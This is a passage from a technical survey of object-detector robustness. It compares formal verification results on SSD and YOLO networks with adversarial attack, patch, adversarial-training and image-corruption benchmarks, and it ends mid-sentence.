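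An object with a certified IoU of 0.8 could therefore drop to 0.3, or vanish, under an attack that stays within the same ε. Such images are too rare for random sampling to find. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be about √d times as large as the best attack to cause an error, where d is the number of input values. For a 640-pixel colour image, that is a factor of about 1,100. The factor falls to ten if the attacker controls 1% of the directions, chosen at random. Random noise must be so much larger because the effects of random changes to a million pixel values mostly cancel out, while those of an attack add up. The same reasoning applies to detectors, but they aren't linear, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

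*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training with random perturbations made networks more robust to random changes but left their worst-case robustness close to zero. A certificate based on random noise could therefore improve from one version of a detector to the next without the detector becoming any harder to attack.

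## What has been formally verified, from simplified networks to SSD and YOLOv3

Researchers have so far obtained sound proofs only for small detectors, and the proofs differ widely in what they cover. Some allow every pixel value to vary independently, but they either cover only tiny changes or don't guarantee the bounding box's position. Brückner and colleagues guarantee the position on SSD and YOLO models for images that change in a single respect, such as brightness.

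### Detectors that output one box

Many of the test cases come from aviation. Brückner and colleagues cite *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-Based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, as an early example of verification against changes in lighting. Later studies verified networks that find a runway and output the four edges of its bounding box. These networks don't use anchor boxes or choose between candidate boxes.

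Cohen and colleagues certified 97% of boxes on such a network against pixel changes of up to 0.0004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a tenth of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. An ordinary image file cannot store so small a change, so the certified range contains no other image in that format. The result is good evidence for the bounding method, but it offers a deployed detector almost no protection.

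*VerifIoU* (2025) continued the same line of work. Brückner and colleagues describe its models as simple networks that output corner coordinates for one object. Elboher and colleagues used their layer encoding to prove 183 digit cases and 135 runway cases safe, also for networks that output a single box.

Two further studies from 2025 used other ways of bounding the network. Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza, in *Robustness Verification for Object Detectors Using Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, worked with ImageStars. An ImageStar describes a whole set of images as a central image c plus adjustable amounts of other images v₁, v₂ and so on:

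{ c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … : the amounts a₁, a₂, … satisfy given linear limits }

A convolution acts on c and on each v separately, so the verifier can compute the resulting set exactly. When the input to a ReLU could be either positive or negative, the verifier either splits the set in two or replaces it with a slightly larger one. A brightness change needs only one direction v. If every pixel value of a 128-pixel colour image can vary, the set needs 49,152 directions, each of them an image with 49,152 values. Stored in full at four bytes per value, these directions take up 9.7 GB before the first layer.

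Nirala and Sarkar used IBP without branching in *Towards Certified Object Detectors: Certified Runway Detection Using YOLO*. Plain IBP certified nothing in Cohen and colleagues' tests, so a method that relies on it usually needs a network trained to keep its intervals narrow.

Brückner and colleagues, whose work competes with both studies, class them as verifying toy models and object that neither method supports anchor boxes or heads at several scales. The second study has "YOLO" in its title, but that does not imply anchor boxes, since the first YOLO had none.

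### The competition's YOLOv2 network

The YOLOv2 network in the verification competition VNN-COMP has an anchor-based head. Ladner and colleagues give its input as a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. For each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, the network outputs 125 numbers, 25 for each of five anchor boxes: four offsets, a confidence score and 20 class scores. The grid and the total of 845 anchor boxes are the same as in a standard YOLOv2 with a 416-pixel input. The benchmark therefore keeps the output at full size but uses a much smaller backbone and an image with one sixty-fourth as many pixels.

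The property requires only that at least one raw box keeps the object's class with sufficient confidence, and that box may differ from one image to the next. If all 845 boxes count, the property can hold even when the only remaining detection is in the wrong corner of the image. Brückner and colleagues say that the competition's queries concern specific anchor boxes, which would exclude some misplaced detections, but the property still sets no minimum IoU.

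Ladner and colleagues describe the permitted images as "any bounded random perturbations on the input image". A proof has to hold for all of them, so "random" has no effect. Presumably all 8,112 values vary independently within some limit, which the description does not give. The competition's overview table lists between 1 and 308 free inputs for this benchmark, but this is probably a copying error, because the same range appears for an unrelated benchmark on database software.

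The benchmark has 72 cases and a total time budget of six hours, or five minutes per case on average. The table shows the 2026 results for this benchmark and two others from the competition. Each entry gives the number of cases proved, then the number refuted by a counterexample. A dash means the organisers list no result for the verifier.

| Verifier | YOLOv2 (72 cases) | CCTSDB-YOLO (39 cases) | Collins Aerospace (6 cases) |
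|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 / 0 | 11 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
| Vibecheck | 64 / 0 | 11 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 / 0 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 50 / 0 | 11 / 28 | 0 / 6 |
| SuperSimple | 8 / 0 | – | – |
| NNV | – | 11 / 28 | 0 / 2 |
| n2v | – | – | 0 / 6 |

Most of the YOLOv2 cases require more than one pass of bound propagation. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, tries an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with adjustable slopes, and never splits the problem. It proved 8 cases, compared with 66 for α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound and other refinements. Hardware may explain part of the gap, because SuperSimple ran on CPUs and the other four tools ran on a GPU.

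The 66 proofs in 72 cases are better evidence about the verifiers than about the network. They do not show that the network is robust on 92% of photographs, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, may have removed images on which an attack had succeeded. It did so for its benchmark on transformers. The YOLOv2 description mentions no such filter, but no verifier refuted any case, as one would expect if the team had applied one.

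Interest in the YOLOv2 benchmark has grown. The competition has a regular and an extended track, and a benchmark enters the regular one if at least half of the participants vote for it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists YOLOv2 in the extended track, but by 2026 the benchmark had moved to the regular one.

### How far to trust a "proved" verdict

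Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A bug in a verifier can lead it to report an unsafe case as proved safe, an old concern that AI-written code makes more pressing.

To refute a case in the competition, a verifier must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network themselves. They have no such test for a proof, so they count it as wrong only if another verifier produces a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

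Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the regular track. One benchmark in that track, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Vibecheck found 39 of them and proved another 14 cases without a penalty, while α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer. These results are evidence that Vibecheck is reliable in general.

On the YOLOv2 benchmark, no verifier produced a counterexample, so a false proof would have gone unnoticed. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases and Vibecheck proved 64, so at least 58 cases were proved by both. This agreement offers some reassurance, but the two programs use similar bounding methods and could share a mistake.

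### Two benchmarks with little documentation

CCTSDB-YOLO is named after a dataset of Chinese traffic-sign photographs. Ladner and colleagues report only the networks' layer types, their size (about 100,000 parameters) and their number of free inputs (two), so it is unclear whether the networks have anchor boxes or what the two inputs control. Four verifiers settled all 39 cases, each with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. They probably all succeeded because, with only two free inputs, a verifier can split the input range itself into small pieces. The 28 counterexamples also show that a detector can fail within a very small family of images.

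The Collins Aerospace benchmark has a far larger input. Its network has 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million free inputs. The input count matches a 640 × 640 colour image, so the benchmark probably uses the same resolution as many deployed detectors. The listed operations include LeakyReLU, max pooling and squaring. Ultralytics' formula for the width and height of a box also uses squaring, which suggests that the network is a small YOLO model from that company's software with a simplified activation function. This is a guess, because the competition report does not name the network.

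Four verifiers refuted all six Collins cases. Because all six properties were false, the benchmark did not test whether a verifier can prove a true one at 640 pixels. Refuting a property only requires running the network on an image that violates it, which works at any image size.

In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. But the cases range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel, so the network's size alone is a poor measure of their difficulty.

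### SSD and YOLO models with the box position included

Brückner and colleagues require the highest-scoring box to have the right class and to overlap the true box sufficiently. They verified four networks, including the competition's YOLOv2, for which they chose images with a single object. They trained the other three, an SSD and two YOLOv3-tiny models, on runway images from LARD, with average pooling. The SSD has 11.3 million parameters and takes 128-pixel images. One YOLOv3-tiny model takes 64-pixel images and the other takes 128-pixel images.

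For each network, they drew 50 images at random from those it already gets right. They state a time limit of 1,800 seconds per image for the YOLOv3 runs. The table gives the number of images proved robust at each perturbation size ε. The motion blur here is horizontal (0°).

| Network and change | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, brightness | 48 | 45 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
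| SSD, contrast | 49 | 47 | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv2, brightness | 50 | 50 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv2, contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny 64, brightness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 36 | 28 |
| YOLOv3-tiny 64, contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny 64, motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| YOLOv3-tiny 128, brightness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 23 | 12 |
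| YOLOv3-tiny 128, contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny 128, motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Almost all the remaining images are proven failures. At brightness ε = 0.1, for example, the SSD was robust on 40 images and not robust on the other 10. Only three runs in the table timed out, all for the SSD at brightness 0.5. The YOLOv3 models were also tested with blur at 45°, 90° and 135°, and none of those runs timed out, so only three of the 5,600 runs in total were undecided. For these networks and these changes, the counts therefore reflect the detectors' robustness, and the verifier's limits have almost no effect on them.

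The running time rises and then falls as ε grows. The SSD took 29 seconds per image at brightness 0.01, 731 at 0.1 and 6 at 1.0. Intermediate ranges need the most splitting, because small ranges are easy to prove safe and large ones contain failures that are easy to find. On YOLOv2 at brightness 1.0, every run ended without splitting. The 14 SSD settings in the table took about 56 hours, and the same settings on YOLOv2 took two and a half.

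Testing only fifty images also leaves considerable uncertainty about the rest of the test set. If 40 of the 50 are robust, the true share among correctly detected images could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds to nine tenths. Even if all 50 are robust, we can only say with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of such images are not.

### Comparing the four networks

The table gives a rough estimate of how much change a typical photograph tolerates. The share of images that remain robust drops below half between brightness 0.1 and 0.3 for the SSD, between 0.3 and 0.5 for YOLOv2, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the 128-pixel YOLOv3-tiny. More than half of the 64-pixel model's images are still robust at 1.0.

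The SSD and the 128-pixel YOLOv3-tiny use the same dataset and resolution, yet at brightness 0.3 the SSD is robust on 9 images and YOLOv3-tiny on 42. The architecture may not explain this difference, because Brückner and colleagues trained only one network of each kind and trained them differently. For the YOLOv3 models, they mirrored half of the images and often merged several into one, but they do not report comparable steps for the SSD.

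Two of the SSD's 50 images already fail at a brightness change of 0.01, which is two or three steps on the 256-level scale. The detector was probably already close to one of its thresholds on these images, so the choice of thresholds could noticeably change the counts. Brückner and colleagues report an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a class threshold of 0.15 for the YOLOv3 models, but only in their description of the training.

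The larger YOLOv3-tiny is much more accurate than the smaller one, with a mAP of 98.78% against 86.59% at an IoU of 0.5, but Brückner and colleagues point out that it is less robust to brightness and contrast. Its higher accuracy may not be the cause. The selection of images could contribute, because the less accurate model fails on more photographs to begin with, and those drop out of its sample. For the 64-pixel model, the researchers also cropped the photographs so that every runway measured at least 10 pixels, which removes the most distant runways. The models also differ in training length, with one trained for 400 passes through the data and the other for 2,000.

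### What the largest values of ε mean

In the table, the 64-pixel YOLOv3-tiny goes from 49 robust images at contrast 0.8 to none at 1.0, where all four networks have a count of zero. The likely reason is that contrast multiplies pixel values by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At ε = 1.0 the factor can be zero, which makes any image uniform and leaves nothing to detect. These failures are not evidence of a weakness in the detectors, since a person couldn't find objects in a uniform image either.

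The two YOLOv3 models are still robust on 28 and 12 images at brightness 1.0, so the verified images evidently include pixel values above 1 and below 0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the software cut off anything outside that range, adding or subtracting 1 would also produce a uniform white or black image, and every photograph should fail, as it does at contrast 1.0.

No camera records such values. In a real overexposed photograph, the brightest areas turn uniformly white and lose their detail, whereas a verified image with values up to 2 keeps all of it. The proofs at large ε therefore don't cover severe overexposure. At ε = 0.1 the difference is smaller, since it affects only pixels within 0.1 of pure white or pure black.

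Motion blur gives the highest counts. Across all four angles, the lowest count at ε = 1.0 is 43 for the smaller model and 44 for the larger one. But the blur filter is only 5 pixels wide, which is 8% of the width of a 64-pixel image and 4% of a 128-pixel one, so the same setting is a milder test of the larger model. On a 640-pixel image, it would be less than 1%. A proof for this filter is little evidence of robustness to stronger camera shake.

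### One changing number or thousands

Every result in the table above concerns a change with one parameter, which is why ε can be so large. At brightness 0.1 on the SSD, the search went about four splits deep on average. If each split halves the brightness range, four levels of splitting produce 16 pieces, each 0.0125 wide. Over such a short range, the network is almost linear, so the bounds become tight.

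Verification time multiplies with each further parameter. At about 18 seconds per piece in this setting, 16 pieces take about five minutes. If a second parameter such as contrast also needs 16 pieces, one image requires 256 pieces and about 77 minutes. A third such parameter raises the total to 4,096 pieces and about 20 hours. A shadow that darkens only half of the runway needs at least a second parameter, because the proofs for brightness assume the same change everywhere.

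When all 49,152 values of a 128×128 colour image can vary independently, this way of splitting is infeasible, and the bounds start out much wider. The detector itself is also more vulnerable. For example, a filter might detect an edge by subtracting one pixel value from its neighbour. A brightness change adds the same amount to both values and doesn't change the result, but if each value can move independently by up to ε, the result can shift by up to 2ε.

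For a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights wᵢ, the largest possible shifts are

brightness: ε · |w₁ + w₂ + …|

every pixel: ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

If the 49,152 weights have equal size and random signs, the second sum is typically about 222 times as large as the first. A brightness change of 0.1 would then do about as much harm as a worst-case pixel change of 0.00045. Cohen and colleagues obtained their 97% with a pixel change of 0.0004, which is close to this estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because detectors are not linear and the networks differ, but it suggests that the gap between the published values of ε comes largely from the shape of the set of permitted changes.

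| Network | What may change | What the proof guarantees | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway network of Cohen and colleagues | every pixel value, by 0.0004 | IoU of at least 0.5 for the only box | 97% of boxes |
| Competition's YOLOv2, α,β-CROWN | probably every pixel value, by an unstated amount | some box keeps the class and a sufficient score | 66 of 72 cases |
| Competition's YOLOv2, Brückner and colleagues | brightness, by 0.1 | the top box is right in class and position | 47 of 50 images |
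| SSD, Brückner and colleagues | brightness, by 0.1 | the top box is right in class and position | 40 of 50 images |
| YOLOv3-tiny 128, Brückner and colleagues | brightness, by 0.1 | the top box is right in class and position | 50 of 50 images |

The second and third rows concern the same network, but neither result implies the other. The competition's proofs probably cover far more kinds of change, but they would still hold if a box were misplaced. The proofs by Brückner and colleagues rule out a misplaced top box, but only for one kind of change at a time. They would not cover sensor noise, a speck of dirt on the lens or an attacker who alters individual pixels.

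An obvious next experiment would combine the two by checking the top box of this YOLOv2 with every pixel value free. Brückner and colleagues define the problem to include independent limits on pixel values, so their method accepts such a set in principle, but they report no such run. The competition results give some reason for optimism at small ε. The position requirement would make the task harder, because with looser score bounds more of the 845 boxes could rank first, and the verifier would have to show that each one fits the object. A run at one brightness step per pixel, ε = 1/255, would show whether the remaining obstacle is the number of free pixels or the requirement on the box.

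## Attack and image-corruption tests on SSD and YOLO

Formal proofs about detectors cover only small networks, but researchers can test full-size detectors by attacking them or by corrupting their images.

### How attacking a detector differs from attacking a classifier

An attack on a classifier has to change one decision, but to hide an object from a detector, a single altered image has to push every adequate box for that object below the confidence threshold. If the attacker lowers only the best box's score, NMS keeps the next-best box, which it would normally remove as a duplicate.

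Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, do this by lowering the highest "person" score among all the boxes. Once that score has dropped, a different box ranks first and becomes the target of the next step. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, work with the detector's whole training loss, which adds up three kinds of error:

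L = L_position + L_objectness + L_class

The attack moves pixel values in the direction that raises L, but only inside the predicted boxes, and reruns the detector after every step because the boxes change.

An attacker can also aim for one particular failure. Lébé and colleagues used separate attacks on SSD to remove objects, add false ones, change labels, and raise the position error alone. Raising only the position error is difficult with a patch, a small pattern placed on the object. In a pilot experiment in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a patch that minimised only the IoU reduced it to about 0.6 and never hid a person. They therefore multiply IoU by the confidence score, so that the patch has to lower both.

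An attacker can compute gradients on the raw scores and then run the complete detector to see whether the altered image fools it, without analysing NMS. A verifier has to account for NMS on every permitted image at once, which is one reason why full-size detectors have been attacked but not verified.

### Early attacks and the first broad comparison

Attacks on modern detectors date from 2017, when Xie and colleagues published Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). As Pham and colleagues describe it, DAG treats each proposed box as a small classification problem and changes the image until the boxes receive wrong labels. The changes are mostly invisible, but the attacker must be able to edit the image after the camera has taken it.

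Printed patches remove that requirement, since the attacker can wear one. In a well-known 2019 example, Thys and colleagues attacked person detection in surveillance cameras. Liang and colleagues still use two penalties adapted from that attack, one for colours a printer cannot reproduce and one for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

These attacks were hard to compare because each paper chose its own models and limits. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them under the same conditions. It used the 5,000 COCO validation images, at most ten attack steps and, except for patches, a change of up to 10/255 per pixel value. The strongest was an untargeted attack from the TOG family of 2020, which reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 58.1 to 25.8 (a 56% fall) and that of YOLOv3 from 52.8 to 21.7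 (59%). The paper prints 60.22% for YOLOv3, which doesn't match its own mAP values. Random noise of the same size reduced mAP by only 5.9% for Faster R-CNN and 2.8% for YOLOv3.

### Are one-stage anchor-based detectors weaker?

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used a method called EBAD to attack seven detectors on 500 of the photographs. White-box attacks use the target detector's own gradients. For the black-box attacks, which work without access to the target's internals, they prepared the images on one of the other six detectors. The table shows how much of its mAP each detector lost.

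| Detector | Type | White-box loss | Mean black-box loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | one-stage, anchor-based | 43.4% | 4.4% |
| RetinaNet | one-stage, anchor-based | 27.4% | 11.1% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone | one-stage, anchor-based | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| FCOS | one-stage, anchor-free | 18.3% | 6.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage, anchor-based | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| GLIP | pretrained on images and text | 14.9% | 4.6% |
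| DETR | transformer | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The three one-stage anchor-based models have the largest white-box losses, but other results in the same study make it doubtful that a weakness in their design is the cause. When EBAD attacked all 5,000 photographs, Faster R-CNN lost 22.4% and YOLOv3 lost 22.0%. The backbone also has a large effect, since one YOLOv3 in the table lost nearly twice as much as the other.

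The black-box results give a different order, with RetinaNet at the bottom and both YOLOv3 models near the top. YOLOv3 may have had an advantage because it faced fewer attacks from similar networks. Four of the seven detectors share a ResNet-50 backbone, and attacks generally transferred better between detectors with the same backbone.

Pham and colleagues found their attack effective on both one-stage and two-stage detectors, with success rates up to 100% in white-box tests and 98% in black-box tests. So there is no consistent evidence that one-stage anchor-based detectors are weaker than two-stage ones. They appear often in attack papers because researchers often choose to test them. Nguyen and colleagues list SSD, YOLOv2 to YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN as the commonly tested models.

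Object size had a more consistent effect. Attack images prepared on two other detectors reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone by 27% on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and by 14% on objects larger than 96 by 96. Most of the 26 detectors in this test showed the same pattern, but YOLOv3 with its usual backbone did not. Small objects may be more affected partly because a shift of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small box much more than that of a large one.

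### SSD under very small changes

Lébé and colleagues attacked an ordinary SSD as the baseline for their own rebuilt detector. They limited the ℓ2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, to at most ε. Dividing ε by the square root of the number of values gives a typical change per value. For a 300-pixel colour image and ε = 3, this is 3 / √270,000 = 0.0058, or about one and a half steps on the 256-level brightness scale.

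| Test images | ε | Typical change, in brightness steps | mAP, unaltered | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 20 everyday classes, 300 pixels | 3 | 1.5 | 78.7 | 0.0 to 2.6 |
| KITTI, road scenes, 1,024 pixels | 1 | 0.14 | 79.8 | 20.9 to 34.8 |
| LARD, runways, 1,024 pixels | 1 | 0.14 | 95.1 | 1.6 to 16.0 |

The last column gives the range over six attacks, or four for LARD. The runway result is the most striking because the detector is nearly perfect on unaltered images and almost useless after changes averaging a seventh of a brightness step across the image. But an attack can concentrate its changes. A runway often fills only a small part of the image, and the pixel values around it may change by several steps while the rest stay almost the same.

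### Patches against current YOLO models

Liang and colleagues trained a separate patch for each of eleven models, including two recent anchor-free YOLO versions. Each patch is a square placed on the middle of a person and half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, so it covers a tenth of a 100 by 250 pixel box. They pasted the patches into the images digitally and randomly varied rotation and brightness during training to imitate real use.

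Any patch hides part of the body, so a detector may fail even if its pattern is harmless. Liang and colleagues therefore counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. An attack on one of these images succeeds if no predicted box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box.

| Model | COCO: found without patch | COCO: lost to patch | Waymo: found without patch | Waymo: lost to patch |
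|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 96.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s | 95.5% | 66.1% | 75.5% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 94.2% | 63.0% | 65.8% | 80.4% |
| YOLO-World | 96.1% | 25.6% | 75.2% | 25.3% |

The patches had been trained partly on COCO but never on Waymo, a collection of street scenes taken from vehicles. YOLO-World, which finds objects from a text description, was far more robust than the two other YOLO models, and Liang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the individual model than on its family. Because there was only one patch per model, some of the differences could also come from how well each patch trained. The results also depend on the confidence threshold of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.25 would probably recover some of the people counted as lost here, but with more false boxes.

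How many of these failures are dangerous depends on the task. Cao and colleagues argue that mAP overstates the success of patches in driving. A patch may break one good box into several poor ones, or leave a box around only the upper body. Both errors lower mAP, but a car would still brake. They count an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image has no overlap with any predicted box. By this measure, their own patches succeeded in up to 52% of cases on detectors they had not been trained on.

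That rule can count a real failure as a detection when a box on a neighbouring pedestrian touches the hidden person. It would also not suit the runway detectors that verification researchers favour, because a badly placed runway box is a serious error for an aircraft on approach. For YOLO11s, the choice of rule makes little difference. On the three test sets that resembled its patch's training images, the patch caused failures in 78.3% of cases, and in 72.8% the model output no box for the person.

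### What adversarial training recovers and costs

Adversarial training is the most common defence. In each training step, an inner search looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on that altered image:

minimise over θ the average of max L(D(x + δ), g), where δ has size at most ε

Lébé and colleagues applied a published version of this method to SSD on Pascal VOC and attacked the resulting detector with ε = 5. During training, the method generates its examples with only two kinds of attack, on class and on position.

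| SSD | Unaltered | Class attack | Position attack | DAG | Remove objects | Add objects | Change labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |
| The same, with batch normalisation | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 11.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 30.3 |

Adversarial training lowers mAP on unaltered images by 14.6 points and raises it under attack by 15 to 38 points. Attacks still reduce the adversarially trained detector's mAP by 40% to 76% from its level on unaltered images. The last row follows the original recipe more closely by using batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features during training. In that version, mAP on unaltered images falls by 32 points and the gain under attack is smaller, so a poor trade-off in one paper may come from the implementation as much as from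 the method.

The protection also depends on the attack used in training. *PBCAT* (2025) trained FCOS against patches and measured an AP50 (average precision at an IoU of 0.5) of 58.0% under a patch attack on pedestrian images. Training against small changes to every pixel gave a score 28.1 points lower. *AdROD* (2026) also found, in autonomous driving tests, that adversarial training worked when the test attack matched the training attack but worked less well when the object class and patch type changed.

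### ROSAR: retraining a sonar detector

*ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) used a verification tool to produce the training examples. Its detector, a small anchor-free YOLOX-Nano, detects harbour walls in sonar images from an underwater vehicle. The paper defines two robustness properties. The first lets every pixel value x vary between (1 − ε)x and (1 + ε)x, and the second darkens some horizontal lines, as happens when the sonar briefly leaves the water. Both require a chosen box to keep its class and a sufficient objectness score, but neither constrains its position.

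Proving these properties would have taken too much computation, so they ran only the attack built into α,β-CROWN. For each box, they used binary search to look for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. If the attack found nothing within two minutes, they treated the property as satisfied, though they say this is not a formal guarantee.

They then retrained the detector on the successful attack images. For the first property, the mean pixel noise it tolerated rose from 0.0107 to 0.0157, and the median from 0.0073 to 0.0137. For the second, it tolerated lines that were 9.7% darker on average, up from 7.0%. Retraining on patches they had made with a different detector gave a mean pixel-noise tolerance of 0.0098, slightly below the original 0.0107.

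The cost was considerable. These are the results for the model retrained on pixel noise:

| Sonar images | Walls found, before | Walls found, after | False boxes, before | False boxes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82% | 54% | 76 | 15 |
| Taken at the surface | 59% | 37% | 28 | 0 |
| Noisy | 74% | 53% | 143 | 32 |

Average precision rose slightly on all three sets, and Aubard and colleagues took the drop in false boxes as a sign of more reliable detection. But the retrained detector could well be worse for an inspection vehicle that must not miss a wall.

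The gain in tolerance may also be smaller than it looks. The search starts from the boxes that a model detects, and the retrained model detects far fewer. If it dropped mainly the uncertain boxes, which fail at the slightest noise, the average tolerance would rise even if no remaining box had become more robust. Comparing only the boxes that both models detect would show whether this happened. Testing a second attack would also help, since a network retrained on one attack's images may have become more resistant to that attack in particular.

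### How corruption benchmarks work

Benign changes need no search. Researchers take a labelled test set and alter every image with the same program, while the true boxes stay as they are. Most detection benchmarks use 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for classifiers in 2019:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
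- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types has five levels of severity, so the 5,000 COCO validation images yield 75 altered sets, or 375,000 images in total. Michaelis and colleagues applied this approach to object detection in the same year, with a benchmark for autonomous driving in winter. The usual summary score, mean performance under corruption, is the average mAP over all corruptions and severities.

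*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors on these 15 corruptions and ten more that take the depth of the scene into account. Its main score is the mAP under the worst corruption at a given severity, rather than the average. At the middle severity, every detector scored very low, mainly because they failed almost completely on a few of the depth-based corruptions, such as motion blur and fog.

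The same study tested whether results on synthetic corruptions predict results in real conditions for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Models that did well on average over the synthetic corruptions also did well on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The link was weak for synthetic fog alone and for brightness alone. An average score may therefore be a fair guide to performance in bad weather in general, but the researchers did not repeat the test for detectors.

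### Results by architecture

In newer studies, accuracy falls steadily as corruption becomes more severe, and the kind of corruption matters more than the choice between current detectors. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found similar declines on COCO for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETR. The figures below come from *AegisBench* (2026), which simulates disaster conditions in aerial search-and-rescue images, and *Robust Onion* (2026).

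| Detector | Corruption | Measure | Unaltered | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | rain, severity 3 | recall | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| YOLO11 | low light, severity 3 | recall | 0.891 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | glare on water, severity 3 | precision | 0.967 | 0.513 |
| YOLO-World v2, small | pixelation | mAP | 37.5 | 5.3 |
| YOLO-World v2, extra large | pixelation | mAP | 47.5 | 12.6 |

Recall is the share of people found, and precision is the share of boxes that are correct. Rain barely affects YOLO11, but in low light it finds nobody. Averaging the two recall values would give 0.43 and hide this difference. Glare mainly increases the number of false boxes, from 33 to 655, which recall alone does not show.

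Noise and pixelation are especially harmful on COCO. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that YOLO-World's mAP approaches zero under both at high severity. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) found that COCO-trained YOLO models coped well with brightness changes and mild blur, but badly with noise and strong blur. It also points out that the researchers added noise to COCO images after shrinking them, but to their own photographs of tools before resizing. This order can change the result because resizing smooths noise that is already in the image. If resizing averages four pixels into one, independent noise loses half its strength. Verifiers perturb the image at the size the network receives, so their ε corresponds to noise added after resizing.

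In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, detectors with transformer backbones generally withstood corruption better than those with convolutional ones, and detectors that were more accurate on unaltered images also tended to score higher on corrupted ones. No method of proposing boxes was clearly best, but this result is of limited use for comparing one-stage and two-stage detectors because the study describes RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, as two-stage.

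*WiSE-OD* (2025) tests two anchor-based detectors, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, along with FCOS, on infrared images. The effect of a corruption depended on both the detector and the dataset, and noise did the most damage where the original images were of poor quality. None of these corruption results is for SSD or YOLOv3, which have the most formal proofs.

### Why an average and a proof answer different questions

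Suppose r(i, c) is 1 if the detector is correct on image i under corruption c, and 0 otherwise. There are three ways to summarise these values, and they always come out in the same order:

average over i of (minimum over c of r) ≤ minimum over c of (average over i of r) ≤ average over i and c of r

The right-hand side corresponds to mean performance under corruption, the middle to the score under the worst corruption, and the left-hand side to the share of images on which the detector withstands every corruption in the list. The left-hand side can be much lower than the middle because different images can fail under different corruptions. A count of images proved robust corresponds to the left-hand side.

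A proof also covers every severity in a corruption's range and every noise pattern within the limit, whereas a benchmark tests five severities and usually one random noise pattern per image. But a benchmark can include snow or JPEG compression, for which nobody has yet proved anything about an anchor-based detector. It also remains informative when a corruption is so strong that some images contain nothing recognisable. No proof is possible for those images, but the benchmark average still shows how many of the others the detector can handle.

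Good results under corruption can't replace attack tests either. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found no correlation between its detectors' performance under corruption and under attack. This is weak evidence because nearly all the worst-corruption scores were close to zero, and milder corruptions might reveal a connection.

### Bracketing the true robustness

Attacks and proofs do measure the same thing if they use the same network, the same property and the same permitted changes. For one image, let ε* be the size of change at which the detector first fails. Then

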